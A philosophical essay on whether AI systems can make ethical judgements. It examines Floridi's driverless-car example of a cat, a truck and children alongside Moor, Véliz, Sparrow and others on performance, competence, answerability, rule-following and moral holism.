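# Can AI make ethical judgements? Rules, exceptions, and the hard cases of children and animals

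## The claim that machines follow rules but cannot judge

Machine ethics is the study of moral decisions that machines make or appear to make, including whether a machine can make one at all, by what standards, and which decisions people should keep for themselves. A common objection to the field is that a computer can follow instructions, but no set of instructions amounts to knowing what is right. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, gave a short version of this objection in an interview with the consumer technology site Trusted Reviews, published in *Getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions is ‘impossible’, says Oxford professor*.

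Floridi gave the example of a driverless car told to stop every time there is a cat in the road. If a big truck is coming up behind at 70 mph and your children are in the car, he said, the instruction becomes "go and kill the cat". Each correction leads to another, so a programmer would have to keep adding "only if" and "unless" clauses without end. Floridi concluded that nobody can write an algorithm that reproduces human ethics on the road.

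The car in this story follows a rule by giving a stated response (stop) when a stated condition (cat ahead) is met, without checking whether the rule fits the case. The truck and the children are morally relevant features, which are facts that count for or against an action. Together they make an exception, a further fact that reverses what the rule requires. Ethical judgement, which Floridi finds missing, means seeing which features matter, weighing them and reaching a defensible decision, including when no rule fits.

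The interview is part of a longer Trusted Reviews feature, *Death by Driverless Car*, which includes a note that it was first published in 2016. The site republished it in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the 2018 version as *Who's to blame when robot cars kill?*, so the claim is about two years older than the date in that entry.

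### Closed worlds and open ones

Floridi based his conclusion on a contrast between closed and open worlds. In a closed world, the programmer knows every condition that can arise. The usual example is chess, which has 64 squares and a fixed set of legal moves. A road is an open world, where conditions arise that nobody predicted. His example was a chess opponent who pulls out a gun and forbids a move, which no chess program can do anything about, however it is written. A human player has no chess answer either, but she notices that the game is no longer what matters, and Floridi thinks a machine cannot notice this.

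Three years later, Floridi (2019) developed the contrast in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* by distinguishing constitutive rules from constraining ones. The rules of chess are constitutive because they come before any play and generate exactly the acceptable moves. Football's rules are constraining because people were already kicking balls about, and the rules only limited how they did it. The difference determines how a machine can learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, needed only the rules of chess to play 44 million training games against itself in nine hours. By comparison, a standard encyclopedia of human chess openings holds about 6.3 million games from the whole history of chess. Nobody can generate football from its rules in this way, and driving looks much more like football than chess.

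Yet the same paper acknowledges that a machine trained on records of real cases can outperform experts. One of its examples is a diagnostic system trained on 1.36 million visits to a Chinese paediatric centre. Researchers found it comparable to experienced paediatricians on common childhood diseases. A machine can therefore still become skilled in an open world, even though one way of learning is unavailable there.

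The other remedy is to enclose the machine's environment, which Floridi calls "enveloping". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work gives the example of a dishwasher, which succeeds because it works in a sealed box and doesn't need to wash as a person does. The 2016 feature left room for this remedy, since it reported his pessimism as applying to existing road networks. A fenced lane that no cat can enter would give a self-driving car a similarly closed environment.

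By 2025 the intuition had become a formula. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, defines a system's certainty C as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its scope S is the Kolmogorov complexity of its possible inputs plus that of its possible outputs, Kolmogorov complexity being the length of the shortest program that can generate a thing. The conjecture is that

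C × S ≤ k

for some fixed constant k, so that a system of wide scope always keeps some chance of error. Nobody has proved this, and Floridi's own guess is that it will persist as an empirical regularity. The formula also needs repair. The paper sets k below 1, and complexity comes in whole bits, so on a literal reading no system with any scope could be certain, including the formally verified programs that the paper offers as its examples of certainty.

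Applied to roads, the conjecture is much milder than the claim in the interview. It implies that a regulator who demands zero accidents in open traffic is asking for too much and should set a tolerable level of risk. A car might combine a braking controller that engineers have proved correct with a learned vision system that sometimes makes mistakes. Floridi had told Trusted Reviews in 2016 that nothing is completely safe, only safer. If an imperfectly safe car is worth having, it is hard to see why a machine that makes moral decisions imperfectly should be impossible. The formula also assumes that every input has a correct answer against which errors can be counted, and people dispute that assumption in moral cases.

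### Three claims in one example

The cat argument runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

One argument is that a machine only executes algorithms. An algorithm is a finite series of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as long division. Every computer program runs one, so the claim is true, but it is as true of a pocket calculator as of a chatbot. It is an objection only if deciding ethically requires an algorithm *for ethics*, which gives the right answer in every situation. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor granted that there may be no such algorithm but denied that this matters, because people act ethically without one. He saw no reason why a robot could not have an equivalent of whatever procedure people use instead, since computers often produce acceptable answers where no algorithm yields the best one. His reply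 is incomplete because he does not say what the human procedure is. A programmer cannot write down a procedure that nobody can describe, though a machine might still learn it from examples.

Another argument is that there are too many cases to list. Its strong form, which philosophers call uncodifiability, holds that no finite set of usable rules captures what a good judge would decide. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn challenges the weaker form in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022). She observes that the programmers of a chess or Go system cannot anticipate its every move and do not try to, but instead give it procedures for deciding. This also bears on who decides. Trusted Reviews described a car that rounds a blind bend, finds a mother and child in the road, and can only hit them, a tree or an oncoming truck. According to the feature, programmers settled the outcome months or years earlier,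 when they wrote the code. Misselhorn thinks that progress in AI makes this picture doubtful, because the designers of a sufficiently complex system do not know what it will do. However, her evidence comes from board games, which have a clear winner and are closed worlds by Floridi's measure. It shows that unforeseen cases do not in themselves prevent a machine from deciding well, but it shows little about unforeseen moral cases.

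The last claim, which Floridi leaves implicit, concerns who is in the road and who is in the car. If the cat were a cardboard box and the children were luggage, the "unless" clauses would be just as endless, but hardly anyone would call it an ethical problem. Writers on driverless cars often use children and animals in their examples. A year before the feature, Buchanan (2015), in *The ethical dilemmas of the driverless car*, imagined a child running out in front of the car with a cat to one side and a cliff to the other.

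These figures have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. A child's injury matters because of the child, unlike a dent in a car, which matters because of the car's owner. People disagree about whether animals have the same standing or a lesser one, and the question arises even for insects. Misselhorn asks whether a robot vacuum cleaner should spare a ladybird in its path, and mentions a prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. Children and animals are also vulnerable because others can harm them and they are poorly placed to foresee the harm, avoid it, consent to it or protest against it.

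Vulnerable parties raise the stakes, and in some cases people also disagree about the right answer. In Floridi's example, most people would save the children, and the difficulty is writing a rule that gives that answer. Misselhorn describes a car that cannot stop and must hit one of two groups. Hitting two elderly couples and their dog will kill the two women and badly injure the rest; hitting a young woman with a small boy and girl will kill one child and badly injure the other two. A programmer could write a rule for this in one line, but people disagree about what the rule should be, and their own views are inconsistent. In an MIT survey of 2,000 people reported by Trusted Reviews, 76% expected a driverless car to put ten pedestrians before a single passenger, but the car's morality rating fell by a third when respondents imagined themselves as that passenger. Better software might solve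 Floridi's case, but it would not resolve the disagreement in Misselhorn's.

### How a machine comes by its answer

Floridi's argument fits hand-written rule programs much better than it fits some other programs. A rule program contains only the conditions its programmers thought of. It usually works under a closed-world assumption, which means it treats anything its data do not state as false. If nobody wrote in a variable for traffic behind the car, the program acts as if there were no truck.

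Developers build a language model from a large network of adjustable numbers. They run large amounts of text through it and change the numbers step by step so that the network gets better at predicting how the text continues, then train it further to follow instructions and principles. Given a sentence that mentions the cat, the truck and the children, the model computes from all the words so far how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. The truck can change the answer even though no programmer wrote a rule about cats or trucks. The process is still an algorithm, and mostly multiplication and addition. The drawback, in Floridi's comparison of the two kinds of system, is that the model's internal reasoning is opaque and controlling it remains an open problem. Only tests can show whether the truck changes the answer for the right reason.

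Researchers in machine ethics call the two corresponding ways of building a moral decision top-down and bottom-up design. In top-down design, people state the principles and encode them before the machine starts its task. In bottom-up design, the machine works out from examples or experience which features matter. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's 2025 position paper, *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, gives the standard weakness of each: rules cannot cover every scenario, and designers do not control what a learning machine learns. Hybrid designs try to combine the two, and a language model that developers train first on text and then on written principles is roughly a hybrid. The cat argument is therefore the standard objection to top-down design, but it does not rule out bottom-up design, which has a different and perhaps more worrying fault.

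How much ethics a machine needs is a separate matter, and here the usual reference is Moor's division of ethical agents into four kinds.

| Kind of agent | What makes it one | Example from Moor |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, intended or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built an ethical safeguard into it | A cash machine that checks the available funds before paying out |
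| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information in varied situations, and resolves conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will | A normal adult human |

A car that brakes for any obstacle is an implicit agent. To be an explicit one, it would have to register the cat, the truck and the children as reasons and resolve the conflict between them. Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because implicit ones are not enough and full ones may never exist. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025)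 has reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Moor did not think that a lack of consciousness disqualifies a machine, since a chess program plays well without any. He took more seriously the objection that computers lack common sense and do poorly in open, unpredictable environments. Floridi made the same argument seven years later, but Moor treated the problem as an empirical limit that was already changing. He thought a robot with modest competence might do well enough at some tasks, such as distributing aid after a disaster.

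### From 2016 to 2026

When Floridi gave his interview, the closest thing on sale to a self-driving car was a Tesla with Autopilot, which required the driver to keep both hands on the wheel. Autopilot had covered over 130 million miles with one death, in a crash where its sensors failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The industry expected driverless cars by 2020. Floridi dates generative AI, which includes language models, from about 2017, so the systems that now answer moral questions in ordinary prose did not yet exist. Even around the start of 2019, an article in The Conversation grouped moral judgement with the ability to converse as human capacities that machines could not then have.

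A language model in 2026 can take a plain one-sentence description of the case of the cat, the truck and the children and return a decision with reasons, even if nobody wrote the case down for it beforehand. The 2016 claim depended on the assumption that machines could not do this. It remains an open question whether the decision is a judgement or a good imitation of one.

Anyone who has to specify or assess such a decision first needs a standard for what counts as an ethical judgement. They can then ask how many cases a rule must cover, and how much a child or a cat should count in them. Only after that can they sensibly build the decision, either by writing rules with exceptions or by training a system on human judgements and stated principles. The next step is to test whether the system judges or merely imitates, and the last is to deploy it on roads where a truck may be approaching at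 70 mph.

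## Setting the standard: what would count as an ethical judgement

Suppose the car in Floridi's example keeps going, so that the cat dies and the children live. Most people would accept the outcome but could still disagree about whether the car made an ethical judgement. The term has looser and stricter meanings, and much of the dispute about machines comes from people using different ones.

The loosest standard is moral *performance*, which requires the machine to produce morally appropriate outputs, decisions that people can defend, by whatever means. A car with no cat detector would perform well in this one case. It would fail the stricter standard of moral *competence*, which requires the machine to produce appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant features. To meet that standard, the car must have kept going because of the truck and the children, and it would have stopped without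 them. The strictest standard is *answerability*, which requires the decision to be the machine's own, so that the machine can answer for it, as a human driver might have to answer to the cat's owner.

### Performance: a decision that people can defend

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) is the usual starting point for the performance standard. Wallach and Allen rank machines by how much they do without a person and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. A gun with a childproof catch ranks low on both. It has what they call operational morality, because its designers thought about children but the gun itself does nothing further. A machine has functional morality once it can assess a moral consideration itself and respond to it. This falls well short of what an adult human has, but engineers can aim for it without first finding out whether a machine could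 be conscious.

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) adapts this approach to language models. Older criteria for a moral machine included full transparency and predictable behaviour, which made sense when an engineer could read the program's rules. Nobody can read reasons off billions of parameters, so Brophy proposes ten criteria that mostly concern behaviour, including moral concordance (the outputs agree with widely accepted principles), context sensitivity, corrigibility (people can correct the system) and moral imagination. Brophy argues that before deployment people need a reliable stand-in for human moral action, and that behaviour is the thing to assess because a stand-in only has to behave as the original would. Brophy assumes that the models have no moral agency and calls what they can achieve "moral competence", though in the terms used here it is performance.

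The approach also changes what an explanation is for. A language model often explains a decision after making it, and the explanation may not describe what caused the decision. Brophy instead asks whether the stated reasons would justify the output, and calls this standard "sound confabulation". This is a lot to accept, because if the reasons had no part in producing the decision, they are poor evidence about what the system will do next.

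*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) raises a related worry with the example of a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering and tells it not to make people frown or cry. The machine will behave acceptably for a long time, until a child needs a vaccination, which the rule forbids because it might make the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will still be using frowns and tears as a proxy for suffering, and it will go wrong again in the next unforeseen case. Good performance on a set of cases therefore supports predictions only about similar cases. It is weakest as evidence about out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those the system was trained on, and these are the cases Floridi had in mind.

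Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, declines to score systems by how often they match a list of objectively right answers. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that people in a liberal democracy disagree deeply about moral questions. In Misselhorn's example of a car that must hit one of two groups, an examiner who marks one choice as correct is only measuring agreement with the examiner. "Defensible" is therefore a better word than "correct" for what the performance standard requires, even if it makes the marking harder.

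### Competence: deciding because of what matters

The word "because" in the definition of competence has a fairly exact meaning. If the car kept going because of the truck, removing only the truck should make the car stop. Repainting the truck should make no difference. A competent system's decisions change when the relevant features change, but not when only irrelevant ones do.

DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* reports how Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg apply this idea to choosing who receives a donated kidney. Medical compatibility, age, organ quality and time on the waiting list are relevant, while race, gender and religion are not. People disagree about a few other factors, such as alcohol abuse. A system whose choice depended on race would fail the competence standard even when it picked the same patient as a good doctor. DeVita doubts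 that training can supply competence, because he thinks moral knowledge grows out of relationships with other people. He gives the example of an emergency ward after a motorway pile-up, where he thinks the mix of medical and moral facts is too complex to compute. This shows that the task is difficult, as it is for physicians too, but not that a machine cannot do it.

Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. *Analytical* competence is the ability to recognise and understand them, and *practical* competence is the disposition to act accordingly. A person can have one without the other. She may know what she ought to do and not do it, or she may be reliably kind but hopeless at explaining moral reasons. Similarly, a language model could write an excellent paragraph on why the children matter more than the cat, yet still stop for the cat if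 an engineer connected it to the brakes.

This matters when reading claims about current systems. Lazar thinks the best language models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But he also says that his laboratory has worked mostly on analytical competence, and that treating it as a route to practical competence is a bet. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical". On that description, reasoning well is only part of making a moral judgement.

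Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend a more demanding version of the competence standard in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They discuss weapons that select their own targets, and grant for the sake of argument that such a weapon might choose as well as a good soldier.

1. A decision about who lives and who dies is morally defective unless whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
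2. To act for a reason, one must take some fact to be a reason, which requires a belief or a similar attitude.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine's decision about who lives and who dies is morally defective, even when a good person would have decided the same.

They support the opening premise with the example of a racist soldier who fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group. He breaks no rule of war, but most people would still object to sending him. A machine does not hate anyone and is closer to their other example, a sociopathic soldier on whom moral reasons have no effect. The premises are not specific to weapons, so they would also apply to Misselhorn's car.

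An obvious reply is that results matter more than reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) illustrates this with invented figures. A human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks a wrong target 20% of the time, while a weapon with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. On those figures, it is hard to insist on using the soldier. Purves and his colleagues agree with part of this reply. They accept that a machine may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in execution, which they distinguish from mistakes in moral judgement. They also allow that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection.

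*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) reverses the argument, claiming that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to a person who probably won't. Human soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and some act for terrible ones.

Both replies are about whether to use the machine. Neither shows that it makes judgements, and someone could accept both while agreeing with Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that it does not act for reasons. To show that a machine can act for reasons, one has to dispute the claim that it has no beliefs or similar attitudes. That reply comes from the debate over consciousness.

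### Answerability: a decision of the machine's own

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) thinks that even perfect answers would not make a machine moral. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack's organs will save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Adam downloads an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with astounding accuracy, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car. He thinks Brian and Charles are sensible to rely on this help, but that Adam is shallow. If Adam later regrets the choice, he will regret what he did, not what the app calculated.

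Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. In premises:

1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it, whereas anyone competent can do her sums for her.
2. A decision belongs to someone in this way only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse for it.
3. Remorse makes sense only for a being with a life that guilt could blight, and with a face and body that let others tell real remorse from pretence.
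4. Machines have no such life, face or body.
5. So a machine's decisions are never its own, and it cannot act ethically.

The premise about faces and bodies is the weak point. It describes how people recognise remorse in one another, but a person completely paralysed by illness may feel remorse that nobody can see. Sparrow could answer that she had a life among other people before she fell ill. That explains why others are right to credit her with remorse, but it doesn't settle whether a being with a very different history could have it. The story about Adam shows that he should not hand over his decision, but it has little bearing on a car that must decide in half a second with nobody to consult. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, so his argument, if it works, does not undermine the performance standard.

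Véliz reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on feeling. Her title refers to a philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experiences. A *moral* zombie would give to charity, keep promises and apologise without feeling anything. Véliz argues that such a being would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason.

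1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be accountable for doing so.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can value things.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a zombie that stops standing on your foot when you tell it you are in pain. The zombie has never felt pain, so she doubts that your pain was its reason for moving. She requires some acquaintance with pain, but not the same experience, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. She also rejects the "mind-less morality" that Floridi himself defended with J. W. Sanders in 2004, in which an artificial agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the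 source of, but is responsible only if it also has the right intentions. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as open to praise and blame.

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the best answer to Véliz and to the claim about attitudes in the right-reasons argument. Semler argues that none of the capacities required for moral agency (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) needs felt experience. Beliefs are the easiest case. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires and intentions also guide action whether or not a feeling comes with them. Concepts are more demanding. Toddlers act, but they are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts, and a machine would need to use such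 concepts flexibly and tell a moral rule from a mere convention. Semler does not claim that any existing system can do this, only that a lack of consciousness would not prevent it.

Psychopaths, who can be intelligent and argue about morality but feel no guilt, are some evidence for Véliz's view. The evidence is ambiguous because psychologists disagree about whether psychopaths fail to grasp moral reasons or grasp them but don't care. If they grasp them but don't care, they have Lazar's analytical competence without the practical kind, which would mean that humans need feeling to turn one into the other. A machine might get its disposition to act from training instead. Véliz would call this conformity, not valuing. The two sides then disagree about what valuing is, which no fact about machines will settle.

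### The responsibility gap

Answerability also matters in practice, because when a machine kills someone and nobody chose that outcome, people want to know who answers for it. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, and Sparrow made it famous three years later in an argument about autonomous weapons. He held that just war requires that someone can fairly answer for a wrongful death. The programmer cannot if she could not have predicted what the weapon would do, the commander cannot if he did not control its choice of target, and the weapon cannot because nobody can punish it. He concluded that nobody should deploy such a weapon. A driverless car raises the same problem, with the manufacturer and the passenger in place of the programmer and the commander.

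There are several ways out.

- Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They ask instead whether the technology distributes risk fairly.
- The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes on the premise about the machine, and argues that a useful military robot must be able to interpret human blame and respond to it.
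- Sparrow's own later paper places responsibility on designers and users, who become responsible for whatever the machine does, including what they could not anticipate.

A robot that improves when people blame it would be useful, but this looks more like retraining than answering for something. Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging". The last solution, in which those who deploy a machine take on responsibility for its surprises, is the most convincing because it matches how people treat other risks. The owner of a dangerous dog did not choose the bite, but he chose to keep the dog and let it off the lead. This solution fits badly with Sparrow's earlier argument, however, because it leaves no responsibility gap. Véliz worries about the reverse error, in which a company calls its algorithm a moral agent and lets it take the blame. Whoever specifies a car can prevent this by naming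 the people who will answer for it before it goes on the road. The car itself does not have to meet the answerability standard if those people do.

### Testing the argument "it only executes algorithms"

None of the arguments so far depends on the fact that computers run algorithms. The popular argument does, and it is much simpler.

1. A computer only executes an algorithm, which is a set of rules.
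2. Whatever only follows rules cannot judge.
3. So a computer cannot judge.

Versions of it also appear in academic work. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser give a more careful version, in which a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could write that judgement down as a complete list of principles. They mostly argue that nobody can, and treat the link between programming and principles as nearly obvious. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the link is not obvious, because in bottom-up design the programmer's instructions concern statistics and contain no moral principles.

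The short argument fails for the same reason. The word "rules" changes meaning between its first and second lines. A language model executes arithmetic rules, but the rules that seem incompatible with judgement are moral ones, such as "stop for a cat". A system can follow millions of arithmetic rules exactly without applying any moral rules.

Philosophers would say that the two kinds of rule belong to different levels of description. A chess program does only arithmetic, and it also defends its queen. Both descriptions are true, but the second is more useful for predicting its next move. Similarly, "it multiplied the numbers" and "it gave more weight to the children than to the cat" could both be true of one event in a language model. But this argument shows only that the higher-level description is possible. A pocket calculator also does arithmetic, and no moral description fits it. Whether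 one fits a given model depends on the evidence for competence, such as whether its answer changes when the truck is removed.

We can test the argument by applying it to people. A brain consists of cells that respond to chemical and electrical signals, and no single cell knows what a child is. If a system cannot judge because its smallest steps involve no judgement, then people can't judge either. Defenders can fairly reply that a brain may be like a planet, which doesn't execute an algorithm even though an astronomer can use one to calculate its orbit. Even if that is right, they still have to explain why executing an algorithm prevents judgement when obeying the laws of chemistry does not.

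Two explanations are available. One is that brains are conscious and computers are not, but then the argument depends on consciousness, which makes it Véliz's argument, and Semler's reply applies. The other comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, who held that a list of discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. That is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and people can test it. Philosophical Disquisitions adds a harder case, a computer that emulates a human brain cell by cell. Nobody has built one, and it may be impossible. Such an emulation would run entirely by executing an algorithm, so anyone who relies on the short argument would have to deny that it judges, however closely it matched the person.

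### Applying a rule already takes judgement

The argument also assumes that following a rule and exercising judgement are separate activities. Immanuel Kant gave a reason to doubt this in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule specifies what to do in cases of a certain kind, so to use it one must recognise that the present case is of that kind. A further rule could help with this, but one would then have to recognise that the further rule applies, and so on without end. At some point a person has to see that a case falls under a rule without relying on another rule. Kant called this ability judgement. He thought that practice and examples could sharpen it but that no teacher could supply it as a set of instructions, which is why a doctor or a judge may know excellent rules and apply them badly.

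Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a pupil who is learning to add 2. The pupil gets the series right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not a further interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do.

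Unlike Floridi's regress, which grows out of exceptions, Kant's arises even for a rule that has none. If the rule were "stop for a cat", with no "unless" clauses, somebody would still have to decide whether it covers a dead cat, a toy cat or a lynx. In a real car, a vision system trained on many images would determine whether there is a cat ahead, so even the simplest hand-written rule would depend on something nobody wrote as a rule.

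Computers stop the regress without judgement. A circuit can add two numbers without interpreting the instruction because engineers fixed beforehand exactly which voltages count as which numbers. Nobody has fixed what counts as "harm" or "cruelty" in this way. To apply such words, a machine needs a substitute for Kant's judgement, and learning from examples is the obvious candidate, as it was for Kant's doctor.

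The popular claim that machines follow rules but cannot judge therefore runs into difficulty on either meaning of "follow". In a loose sense, a thing follows a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. Computers do that, but so do planets and brain cells, and it is no obstacle to judging. In a strict sense, to follow a rule is to understand what it requires in a new case. That takes some judgement, so a machine that followed rules in this sense would have some. Brophy avoids the problem by denying that language models follow rules in any robust sense. On this view they approximate patterns in data, which is a reason for caution about them but a different objection from the popular one.

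The regress still leaves a gap between recognising that an animal is a cat and recognising that the rule about cats should give way because of the truck. Floridi said machines lack the second skill, and a system might have none of it even if it is very good at the first.

### What a behavioural test can settle

Tests of behaviour are good evidence about performance and partial evidence about competence. An examiner who varies the truck, the children and the cat one at a time can catch a system that relies on a proxy, though there may always be another proxy she did not think to vary. Tests cannot establish answerability, because a moral zombie would pass every one by definition, and Sparrow argues that no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether it reflects the machine's inner state. If Semler's account of agency is right, evidence about how a system functions would bear on whether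 it is a moral agent, but no test can show that the account is right.

| Standard | Evidence that bears on it | Can a behavioural test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: the machine reaches defensible decisions | Its decisions in many varied cases, marked by people who accept more than one defensible answer; its record in use | Yes, for cases like those in the test |
| Competence: it reaches them because of the morally relevant features | Whether decisions change with relevant features and only with those; whether actions match stated reasons; study of the system's internal workings | In part |
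| Answerability: the decision is its own, and it can answer for it | Arguments about sentience, remorse and what it takes to value something; whatever scientists learn about consciousness | No |

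## Counting the cases a rule must cover

Floridi's example adds one "unless" at a time, which suggests that there are too many cases for any programmer to cover. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts bear on whether the car should stop for the cat, such as whether a truck is close behind, children are aboard, the road is wet or a cyclist is alongside. Each fact doubles the number of possible situations, so 20 facts give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A person who gave one verdict a minute, day and night, would need about two years to judge every situation.

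This argument works against the programmer only if she has to fill in the table row by row, which she usually doesn't.

### When features add up and when they interact

Suppose the car keeps a score for braking and brakes if the total is above zero. The cat adds 4 points, a truck close behind subtracts 3, and children aboard subtract 2. The car brakes with the truck alone (a score of 1) or the children alone (a score of 2). With both, the score is −1 and the car keeps going, although nobody wrote an exception for that combination. If 20 features add up in this way, 21 numbers cover every case: a starting score and one weight for each feature. Someone who thinks the car should not brake in front of a truck even when only adults are aboard can change the truck's weight from −3 to −5, and that one change applies to all 524,288 situations that include a truck.

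Adding up weights fails when a feature can count for or against an action depending on another feature. Suppose a car on a two-lane road should brake only if it is in the same lane as a cat. Being in the left lane then counts towards braking if the cat is also on the left, but against it if the cat is on the right. No choice of weights gives the right verdict in all four cases. The scores of the two same-lane cases always add up to the same total as the scores of the two different-lane cases, yet the first total must be above zero and the second must not. Adding a number for the combination "car left and cat left" fixes the problem. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a scheme with a number for every pair needs 211 numbers. Including the 1,140 groups of three brings the total to 1,351. The programmer needs the full table only if any combination of features may reverse the verdict.

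| How the features combine | Numbers to set for 20 features | Numbers to set for 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| They simply add up | 21 | 41 |
| Pairs can interact | 211 | 821 |
| Groups of up to three can interact | 1,351 | 10,701 |
| Any combination can reverse the verdict | 1,048,576 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

A better description can also remove an interaction. If the programmer replaces the two questions about lanes with one, "is the cat in the car's lane?", the effects of the features can simply be added together again.

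The argument from the number of cases therefore depends on how morally relevant features interact. Survey researchers can look for interactions in people's answers, but philosophers were already debating how extensive these interactions are in the 1970s, and some think there is no limit to them.

### Holism: reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism, the thesis that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side" (Dancy, quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*). A child's laughter is normally a reason to let a game go on. But if the game is pulling a cat's tail, the laughter is no reason to let it continue, and may be a reason to stop it sooner, because the child is learning to enjoy cruelty.

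The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains holists' terms for this. The cat's pain is a *defeater* because it leaves the laughter with no weight, whereas a heavier opposing reason would outweigh the laughter without reducing its weight. An *enabler* is a background condition that a reason depends on, such as the other players having joined in willingly. An *intensifier* adds weight to a reason. If the child had been ill in bed for a month, for example, the laughter would count for more.

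Dancy uses holism to support particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Moral Particularism*, calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not require. Generalists think that moral judgement does depend on principles. Two of them, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, reply that reasons can change direction in a regular way. They point out that Kant accepted a holist principle, that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when morality permits both the happiness and the means to it.

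The arithmetic supports them. A program can handle the case of the laughing child with one number for the laughter and another for the pair "laughter and an animal in pain". Holism rules out the 21-number scheme, but a programmer who accepts holism may need only 211 numbers to cover pairs of features, or 1,351 to cover triples as well. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". That would matter to a philosopher who wants principles to explain why actions are right, but an engineer could use an accidental pattern as long as it held in the cases the car will encounter.

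Other philosophers think the reason stays the same. On their view the full reason is "the child is enjoying a harmless game", not the laughter alone, and it always counts in favour. This is like replacing two questions about lanes with one. But as the description grows, it fits fewer cases, until each reason applies only once and is no use as a guide. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity defends a middle position, that some features switch between counting for and against an action and others never do. If he is right, a programmer can fix the sign of some weights permanently and look for interactions only among the rest.

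The philosopher Selim Berker takes particularists to believe that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. But to call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an action, and Berker argues that "counts in favour" loses its meaning if there is no way, even in principle, to combine what counts for an action with what counts against it. Particularists could accept a formula, but that would commit them to many principles without exceptions.

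### Uncodifiability: when no list is long enough

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) contains the classic argument that a moral outlook can't be fully codified. McDowell thinks that however carefully someone writes down her moral outlook as rules, a case will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the rules never fully captured her outlook.

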